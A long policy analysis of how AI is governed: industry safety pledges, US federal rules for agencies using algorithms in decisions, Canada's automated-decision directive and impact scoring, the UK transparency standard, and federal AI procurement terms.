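David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, praised the signatories for "accepting responsibility" for safety. A better argument for self-policing is that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and can change a test within days of learning that it misses something. They can also agree on audits while Congress is still debating whether to require them. Each company also has a reason to care about the others' mistakes, because a disaster at one would lead to regulation of them all.

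American nuclear power is probably the best precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. It kept its detailed findings confidential, as the AI companies may do, but shared its ratings with the companies' chief executives, so those with badly run plants were embarrassed in front of the peers whose opinion mattered most. Safety at American plants improved a lot over the following decades, and many in the industry give the institute part of the credit.

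But the institute worked alongside a regulator that could close plants. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute had been complaining about the plant's management for years but had no power to close it. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models.

Some of the companies seem to accept that they need something firmer than pledges. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. It is an odd model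 for voluntary self-regulation, because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. A real AI equivalent would need an act of Congress.

Competition is the main reason to doubt the voluntary version. A company that delays a model because of an auditor's warning loses customers to a rival whose auditor was more lenient or whose executives ignored the warning. If the *Times* report is right, OpenAI's staff warned of the problem before the break-ins and its executives did not act. More internal checking would not have fixed that. An independent board committee might have, if its members heard the warnings and were willing to overrule the chief executive, but the accord gives outsiders no way to check either condition.

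Microsoft did not sign the accord and now wants more than pledges. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. It describes the current race as having "no clear finish line" and no rules. Microsoft can afford compliance better than a start-up can, so its support for regulation is partly self-interested. It also made the 2023 commitments and has had three years to see what such promises achieve.

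The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into regulation. Congress could do much of this cheaply by requiring the companies to publish a summary of each audit and by setting rules on who may conduct one. The six signatories have already promised to pay for the audits, so they would struggle to argue that they cannot afford them.

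## United States rules for agencies that decide with algorithms

A president can order federal agencies to run safety tests on AI but has to negotiate with AI companies over such tests. Trump and Biden have both ordered agencies to run them, and the rules have stayed in place through two changes of administration. The rules apply when an agency relies on AI for an important decision about people, such as whether to pay a benefit or admit a traveler.

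### From principles to a checklist

Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. The order (Federal Register, 2020) lists nine principles for AI in government, including that it should be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. It also required agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which was more useful because an agency can claim to follow principles like these without changing much. Agencies had to check each use against the principles and plan to fix or retire any that fell short, but they only had to "strive" to carry out those plans, as far as existing resources allowed.

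Congress put some of this into law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance for agencies, and a December 2022 law required the inventories. A new president can revoke the order but can't cancel either requirement.

OMB finished the guidance in March 2024, under Biden. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as M-24-10, turned the principles into specific requirements. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

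Trump's OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept most of the checklist. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the memorandum numbered M-25-21, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks". Every agency still needs a chief AI officer, a senior official who promotes AI and oversees its risks. Agencies must still test risky systems, assess their effects, monitor them and offer appeals. The main differences are these:

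| | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Extra time | Up to a year, if OMB agreed | No provision |
| Discrimination | Test for gaps between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe data on protected groups and any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination |
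| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Not required |
| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, where possible |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Small pilots | No general exemption | Exempt from the minimum safeguards |

The loss of notice probably matters most. M-24-10 required notice for decisions such as the denial of benefits. People who don't know that software flagged them can't argue that the software was wrong. Michigan's unemployment claimants had a similar problem.

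### Which systems count as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
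- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information.

A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk posed by people who apply to enter the country.

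Under M-24-10, only an agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption. Doing so required a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now any appropriate official can rebut it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the document if it asks. Agencies must also publish a summary of each decision.

Both memoranda use the phrase "principal basis" in their definitions, but Biden's list of presumed uses was wider. It covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so an agency had to argue that such a tool did not belong in the category. The new list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis. This makes the presumption nearly circular, because an agency must decide that a tool meets the main part of the definition before the presumption applies.

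Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, objects that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, since it often informs a human. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, though it would also cover a lot of trivial software. A worse flaw in the current test is that a caseworker who sees a fraud score of 97 next to a name will find it hard to ignore, even if the agency's manual says the caseworker decides. Under M-24-10, agencies were supposed to train staff against this tendency, known as automation bias, but the new memorandum doesn't mention it.

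Both memoranda also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. That could exclude a program like Michigan's MiDAS, which treated a failure to reply as fraud. The memoranda would not have applied to MiDAS anyway, because they bind only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food aid, largely with federal money, and M-24-10 expressly did not require agencies to make the safeguards a condition of their grants.

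### The minimum practices

An agency has to follow these practices for each high-impact use:

1. Before launch, it tests the system in a way that reflects real-world results and plans how to reduce the risks. If a vendor will not share its code or data, the agency can put questions to the system and study the answers.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, costs, data and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Unlike Canada's version, the assessment produces no score.
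3. After launch, it monitors the system for harm and for changes in the software, the data or the way people use it.
4. It trains the staff who act on the output and makes sure that people oversee the system. Where practicable, it also adds a fail-safe that limits the damage from a mistake.
5. It gives people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. It can use an appeals process that it already has.

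Agencies must also let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

Requiring a signature is sensible because it makes a particular official responsible for the decision to go ahead. But the checklist sets no maximum error rate. M-24-10 told agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. M-25-21 leaves out that instruction, though a similar principle remains in Executive Order 13960.

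### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", but it can keep the rest of the computer system running.

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, and only for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would do safety or rights more harm than good, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer must then tell OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that the waiver is still justified, and publish a summary. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, calls this standard more permissive than Biden's, but the two memoranda word both grounds identically. Both rely on the chief AI officer to apply the grounds strictly, even though the officer's job includes getting the agency to use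 more AI.

Pilots are easier to exempt from the minimum practices. A pilot qualifies if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The memorandum does not define "limited", and the exemption could cover many systems. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known stage were either pilots or not yet in use.

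No outside body has to approve any of these decisions. OMB can demand documents from an agency and pressure it, but the memorandum sets no penalty for keeping a noncompliant system running.

### A fraud flag, from classification to appeal

In a hypothetical example, a federal agency that pays housing aid to 100,000 households buys a machine-learning tool to score each claim for likely fraud. The memorandum's list of presumed uses includes detecting fraud against government services.

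If the agency suspends payments whenever a score passes a cutoff, the score is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If an investigator gathers other evidence first, the agency could argue that the evidence is the basis and that the score only determined which file to open. An official could then write to the chief AI officer, and the safeguards would not apply. The rest of this example assumes the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact.

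In testing, the agency finds that the tool catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. That sounds good, but if only 1% of the claims are fraudulent, the numbers work out as follows:

- 1,000 households commit fraud, and the tool flags 800 of them.
- 99,000 households are honest, and the tool flags 4,950 of them.
- Of the 5,750 flags, 86% are wrong.

The tool is right about roughly 95% of households, so a test that measured only overall accuracy would hide the problem.

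The impact assessment has to compare the tool with what the agency already does. If investigators now pick files at random, they find one case of fraud in every 100 files. With the tool, they would find about 14. The assessment should therefore recommend using the tool to choose which files to check, but rule out using it to decide whose rent assistance to stop, since about 86 of every 100 files it flags would involve no fraud.

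After launch, rents rise sharply, and the tool, which was trained on older claims, starts to flag the figures that honest households report. Investigators clear a growing share of the flags. If the agency tracks that share, it can retrain the tool or switch it off. It should also tell investigators that about six in seven flags are wrong, so that they don't treat a flag as proof. A suitable fail-safe would be to keep paying a household until an investigator has checked its file.

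If an investigator still wrongly decides against a household, the household gets a letter that gives the reason and explains how to appeal, and a person reviews the case. M-24-10 would have required the letter to mention the tool, but the memorandum doesn't. Without that notice, the household can send in its lease and bank statements, but it has no reason to ask how often the tool makes this kind of mistake.

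### How agencies treated the earlier orders

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made the first systematic check of federal compliance with Trump's 2019 AI order, the AI in Government Act and Executive Order 13960. They found 45 requirements and searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that the government had met them, but could verify fewer than 40%. Nearly half of agencies had published no inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

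Some agencies may have done the work without announcing it, so the true share could be higher than 40%. That can't explain the missing inventories, because agencies were supposed to publish them. Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leadership, and vague instructions about which agencies and kinds of AI the rules covered.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reached a similar conclusion a year later. The government had not created an official job category for AI staff, for example, and OMB had still not issued the guidance the 2020 act required.

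Agencies complied much better with Biden's October 2023 order than with the 2019 order. GAO checked 13 of the 2023 order's management and hiring requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. The White House asserted that agencies had met every deadline. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined government-wide duties and found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI. Under the 2019 order, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the required plans.

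That is real progress, but publishing a plan is much easier than testing a system. Wang and colleagues read 42 of the plans and found that only nine explained how the agency would implement safeguards for generative AI. They also found that 89% of agencies' publicly named chief AI officers already held another major post. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that sought money for these officers and their staff asked for an average of $270,000, which would pay for very few people.

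The harder requirements were due in December 2024, and many agencies asked for more time. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a government web page, lists independent evaluations, impact assessments and measures against emerging risks as the requirements they most often wanted to postpone. These three form the core of the checklist. OMB considered whether refusing an extension would force an agency to switch off AI that an essential service relied on. M-25-21 then set a new deadline, 16 months after the original.

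Agencies also had to produce new compliance plans by the end of September 2025. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found about 20 of these plans.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

In April 2026, OMB published the government-wide inventory for 2025, which lists 3,611 AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at 105%, while Brookings starts from a higher count for 2024 and puts it at 69%. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because the agency began to list research projects.

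Agencies classed 445 uses (12%) as high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) classed as affecting rights or safety a year earlier. They also listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under the memorandum but that officials had decided were not, about one for every four classed as high-impact.

Some of those decisions are surely right, but they deserve scrutiny. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those in Biden's categories were now high-impact, while agencies had downgraded 32 and upgraded eight others. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were for law enforcement at the Justice Department, and the 32 included machine learning that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

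Agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation. An empty field doesn't prove that an agency skipped a test, and the figure may not reflect updates that some agencies posted in April. Still, an agency that had done the work could have filled in the form, which is mostly multiple choice.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline of April 3. The results up to about a week later were mixed:

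| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk fields for 90 high-impact systems and moved four others out of active use |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact system and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact systems |
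| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one high-impact system in use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs has most of the government's high-impact systems, so its answers are important. Homeland Security's silence is more worrying, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had a year's warning, and M-24-10 had required similar safeguards since March 2024.

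FedScoop describes only one waiver, which the Energy Department used to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labeled the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. No agency had an extension, because M-25-21 doesn't offer any.

NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each reported a high-impact system that had not yet met all the required practices. As far as the reporting shows, neither agency had stopped using its system or waived the missing steps, although the memorandum requires one or the other for a system in full use. The lack of waivers therefore does not show that agencies are following all the practices. The duty to stop seems to have led agencies to review and relabel systems, and sometimes to retire them, but they have not treated it as a firm rule.

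### What the inventories leave out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory. The Defense Department must still apply the safeguards to high-impact AI outside its national security systems, but the public cannot see which of its systems are high-impact. Because of the exemption, GAO had to leave the department out of its count of uses when it reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies.

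Other agencies can omit basic research and AI inside national security systems from their inventories. They can report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents or summarizing long reports, once for the whole agency, unless a use is high-impact. They can withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they can't withhold entries to avoid embarrassment. According to Brookings, the inventories don't cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, deployed in agencies.

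Even a complete entry shows little about how well a system works. Agencies report on the form whether they tested the system, but not the results. The form has no field for the error rate, the number of people affected or the number of successful appeals. Michigan could have answered yes to most of the questions about MiDAS, even though the system had a very high error rate.

Some entries have also become less informative. In 2024, Veterans Affairs explained what it was doing to protect veterans from risky uses. Friedler told FedScoop that the 2025 version had less detail, which gave her "a lot less confidence" in the care taken with the systems, but the department added its answers on safeguards that April. Some agencies also don't give each use a permanent identification number, so outsiders can't always tell whether a system has disappeared or just changed its name.

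### What a person harmed by a system can claim

The household in the example could not sue the agency for skipping a test or an impact assessment, because neither the order nor the memoranda create private rights. It could still challenge the decision to stop its aid.

The household would normally have to use the agency's own appeal first. After that, a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or breaks a statute. An agency that stopped payments based only on a score would have trouble defending its decision. The household could also argue that the agency ignored its own rules. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the rules are meant to protect individuals, but the government would reply that M-25-21 is internal management and point to its statement that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

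People can also challenge these decisions under the Constitution, because the government can't take away a benefit without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. A test showing that 86% of flags are wrong would be strong evidence on the risk of error. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that Idaho's formula for setting disabled adults' Medicaid budgets violated due process, partly because it relied on unreliable data. But *Mathews* allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing.

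A 1988 law on computer matching may help more in ordinary cases. When an agency compares its records with another agency's to find people who should not receive a benefit, it generally has to verify a match independently before cutting anyone off. It must also tell the person what it found and give them time to contest the finding. The law applies whether or not the software counts as AI, so it can cover simple programs that the memoranda exclude.

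Discrimination is hard to challenge in court because a constitutional claim generally requires proof that the government intended to discriminate. Showing that a tool makes more mistakes about one racial group is not enough. M-24-10 required agencies to look for such disparities and reduce harmful ones even when nobody intended them. M-25-21 dropped that duty, and the courts are unlikely to impose a similar one.

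All of these claims are difficult for people who don't know that an agency used AI. They might learn about it from the inventory, a records request or documents disclosed in a lawsuit. The impact assessment could then be useful evidence, especially if it shows that officials knew about a high error rate and signed anyway.

A household that wins its case can usually get its aid restored, along with the payments it missed, but it is much less likely to be compensated for losing its home in the meantime. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to let people seek damages from officials who had wrongly cut off their Social Security disability benefits. But in 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed that state's claimants to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

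## How Canada and the United Kingdom regulate their own automated decisions

Canadian federal departments have had to assess new decision-making software since April 2020, more than four years before US agencies faced a similar deadline. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the resulting score determines which safeguards it must adopt. Under the United Kingdom's less demanding Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe the tools they use, but the standard doesn't require them to make those tools safer.

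The Treasury Board, a committee of Canadian cabinet ministers that oversees how the government is run, launched the directive in March 2019 and last amended it in June 2025. The directive binds departments as internal policy, much as an OMB memorandum binds US agencies.

### Which decisions the Canadian directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when software makes or helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, deciding whether someone may enter the country, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The directive protects federal employees and foreigners applying from abroad as well as Canadians.

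Software can count even if it doesn't use AI or make the final decision. A tool that only scores an applicant or summarizes a file for an officer counts, and so does a program that applies human-written rules in place of someone's judgment. A program like Michigan's MiDAS, which the US minimum practices could exclude, would probably qualify, because treating a failure to respond as fraud is a judgment. A program that only applies a limit set in law, such as a minimum age of 18, does not count. Pilot projects are covered once their results affect real people.

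The directive's exemptions are a bigger weakness. It applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with nearly every Canadian adult. The armed forces, the Auditor General and other officers of Parliament are also exempt. National security systems are exempt too, although the Treasury Board asks departments to comply as far as security allows. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

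Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that condenses visa files so that officers can decide faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's visa system, reports immigration lawyers' complaints that Chinook led to generic refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. A new tool would not be exempt on either ground, because the scope guide includes summaries that officers use to judge eligibility. Chinook itself might be exempt because of its age, unless it has since changed significantly.

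### From 65 answers to an impact level

The algorithmic impact assessment is an online questionnaire that a department completes at the design stage and again before launch. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and most answers carry points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the current maximums:

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
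|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups affected | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can be explained, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 |
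| **All risk questions** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation measures | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which requires at least 62 points, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: up to 25% is level I (little to no impact), 26–50% is level II (moderate), 51–75% is level III (high) and above 75% is level IV (very high).

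A benefits tool with a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, would be at level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score would fall to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, which is level II, but with 61 points its score and level would stay the same.

The deduction changes the level only for systems near the bottom of a band. A level III system can drop to level II if its raw score is below about 59%, and a level IV system to level III if its raw score is below about 88%.

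Many real scores are far from these borders. Canada's employment department uses machine learning to find employment insurance cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for this tool. The mitigation score is too low for a deduction, but the tool is at level I even without one.

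### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties grow with the score. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood after the 2023 amendments:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
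|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice that software makes or supports the decision | Same, plus published documentation on the system | Same as III |
| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, with any denial or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A human makes the final decision | Same as III |
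| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

The June 2025 amendments kept the four levels and, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

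The requirements on notice and explanation are the best part of the directive. At level II and above, someone refused a benefit should learn that software was used in the decision and why they were refused.

### Whether strong mitigation should lower the level

When the benefits tool in the example drops to level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision. The department also no longer needs its top official's approval, and its staff don't have to take the training courses.

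The deduction can be defended on the grounds that a system with good data, an audit trail and a working appeals process is less dangerous than the same system without them. Giving departments credit for such measures also gives them a reason to do more than the minimum. The deduction is modest, and the riskiest systems stay at level IV whatever their mitigation score.

Lowering a system's level in return for mitigation is still a poor trade. Points for protecting privacy can help a department remove the human decision-maker, but privacy protection does nothing for a family wrongly refused a benefit. The questionnaire also gives points for measures the directive already requires, such as providing recourse. In the example, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction from its risk score, while one more point earns a deduction of 13.5. The Treasury Board could base the level on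 the raw score alone and reward strong mitigation in some other way, perhaps with less frequent reviews.

Two other flaws in the scoring are probably more serious. The first is that it adds together points for very different things. The impact and decision areas are worth at most 60 points combined, or 36% of the total, so a system with the worst possible effects on people would only be at level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. It would need about 25 more points from areas such as data and design to reach level III. A crude program that cuts off people's income could therefore get a lower level than a complicated one that does much less harm.

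The other is the instruction that departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions. A team that never checked whether its system harms disabled people gets a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it does.

### How many assessments departments have published

Very few assessments were public after five years. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 in 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) found 22 that August.

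In November 2025, the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production. That is far more than the 22 assessments, but many of the registered systems don't decide anything about people and instead translate documents, answer staff questions or detect oil spills. The register also includes the exempt revenue agency. But it leaves out rule-based software that the directive covers, and only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it.

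So the number of missing assessments is unknown, and the register does little to help because its entries have no field for whether an assessment exists. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, suggests adding links to the assessments. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she writes that departments' assessments are meant to be published on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

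*The Globe and Mail* reported in February 2021 that Canada's Department of National Defence had used AI hiring tools without an assessment.

Late publication is harder to prove. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the directive's problems, and the 2023 text requires departments to publish their assessments before launch. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the immigration department released its assessment for automating some visas for Ukrainians in January 2023, ten months after the program opened. The department may have added the automation after the program opened, and the portal's listing doesn't give launch dates.

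The Canadian government also seems to have had trouble checking compliance. For the 2025 amendments, officials proposed that, before a system launches, a senior official in each department sign a summary of how it meets the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* says the goal was to "increase and verify" compliance. The Treasury Board can penalize departments under federal financial management law, but it is not known to have done so over a missing assessment.

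### Departments that grade themselves

The most common criticism of the assessment is that departments fill it in themselves. The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* lets them use it as many times as they need and displays the score, so a team that wants to avoid level III can see which answers would put it there. The team could lower its score without lying, because questions such as how reversible a harm is leave a lot of room for judgment.

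Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The software automatically finds some applicants eligible, while officers make all refusals. In its assessment, the department rated the system level II overall but rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

In their visa study, Das and colleagues compared this assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Some described official processing estimates of more than a year, and one pregnant applicant feared that her parents would not get visas before she gave birth. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and they can't tell whether software, an officer or a backlog caused a delay. But Das and colleagues argue convincingly that the form gives too little weight to waiting as a harm. They also found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for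 a long answer, and that many of the documents the department cited as evidence are not public.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the people who build a system know it best, so an outside assessor would have to ask them the same questions. Filling in the form may also make them think about the system's risks. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments (2023)*, 38 students completed one of three such forms, including Canada's, for an imagined generative AI system. The study found preliminary evidence that this changed how the students saw the risks, though they also found faults in the forms. Unlike officials, the students did not have a launch date to meet or a program to defend.

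Peer review is a better answer, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that it is required only from level II up. If a department scores its own system at level I, nobody outside the department has to check whether that score is right.

Reviewers may also focus on something other than the impact level. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visa software and concentrated on the modeling. It praised the department's use of decision trees, which are easy to follow, and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision trees because it could explain them. The review was useful for the engineering, but it did not test whether "moderate" was the right impact level. The Treasury Board could have independent assessors rescore a random sample of published assessments, including some at level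 I, which would cost little because there are so few.

Courts are unlikely to fill the gap. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected to the use of Chinook. The Federal Court replied that a visa officer had made the decision and that the court's job was to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### What the British standard makes public

The British government published its transparency standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It is also mandatory for other central government bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It is voluntary for local councils and police forces, although some of them use software to look for benefit fraud or predict crime.

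A department must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. This includes simple chatbots, which Canada's directive leaves out if they only point people to government websites. Each record has two parts. The first is a short description in plain language. The second covers:

- who is responsible for the tool and who supplied it;
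- why the department uses it;
- how staff use its output, and how people can appeal;
- the model and the data behind it;
- the risks, and what the department has done about them.

The Food Standards Agency, for example, published a record of a tool that predicts which restaurants and shops are likely to have poor hygiene, so that councils can inspect them first.

A record has no score and triggers no safeguards, so a tool could be terrible even if the department's description of it is excellent. People's protection comes mainly from data protection law instead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* that special rules apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. People subject to these decisions can demand information, give their side, get a human to intervene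 and contest the outcome.

Those rights depend on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement in practice. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply human involvement inconsistently. An official who approves every recommendation in two seconds adds very little, but the department may still regard the decision as human. Transparency records could help because they have to describe what staff do with a tool's output.

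### How British departments have complied

UK departments were slow to register their tools. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that none had done so since the standard became mandatory, and the public collection then held only nine records. The government released 14 more that December. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in total by January 2025, and departments have published more since.

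Thirty-three records were clearly too few. In a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, 37% of 87 public bodies were already using AI. Not all of their AI tools needed a record, so, as in Canada, the exact shortfall can't be calculated.

Outsiders uncovered some of the most important information. The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on universal credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported on an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the system by saying that a human always makes the final decision, but the model still influences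 who is investigated.

Departments can withhold details that freedom of information law would protect. Those that look for fraud have an obvious reason to withhold the warning signs their tools use, since publishing them would help people avoid detection. That reason doesn't extend to how often a tool flags honest claimants, because a fraudster couldn't use that information.

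## Using federal purchasing to change what AI companies build

A government can influence what AI companies make by choosing what to buy, as well as set rules for how officials use software. In July 2025, Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In early 2026, his administration tried to cut Anthropic off from government work after a dispute over contract terms. Courts still disagree about how much of the attempt was legal.

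### Why a buyer can demand more than a regulator

A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would have to pass Congress, and courts would probably strike it down under the First Amendment. But an agency can ask for a neutral chatbot for its own staff in the contract, and a company that dislikes the term can turn down the work. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, can choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys.

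Executive Order 14319 relies on a distinction between regulating AI models and buying them. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's official text in the Federal Register, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

In practice, the government and commercial markets are hard to separate. Training a special model for the government is expensive, so a developer may prefer to change the model it sells to everyone. Neither is necessary if a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) meets the government's requirements.

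### The two principles

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The law firm Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* notes that the order cites models that altered historical facts or showed bias based on race or sex.

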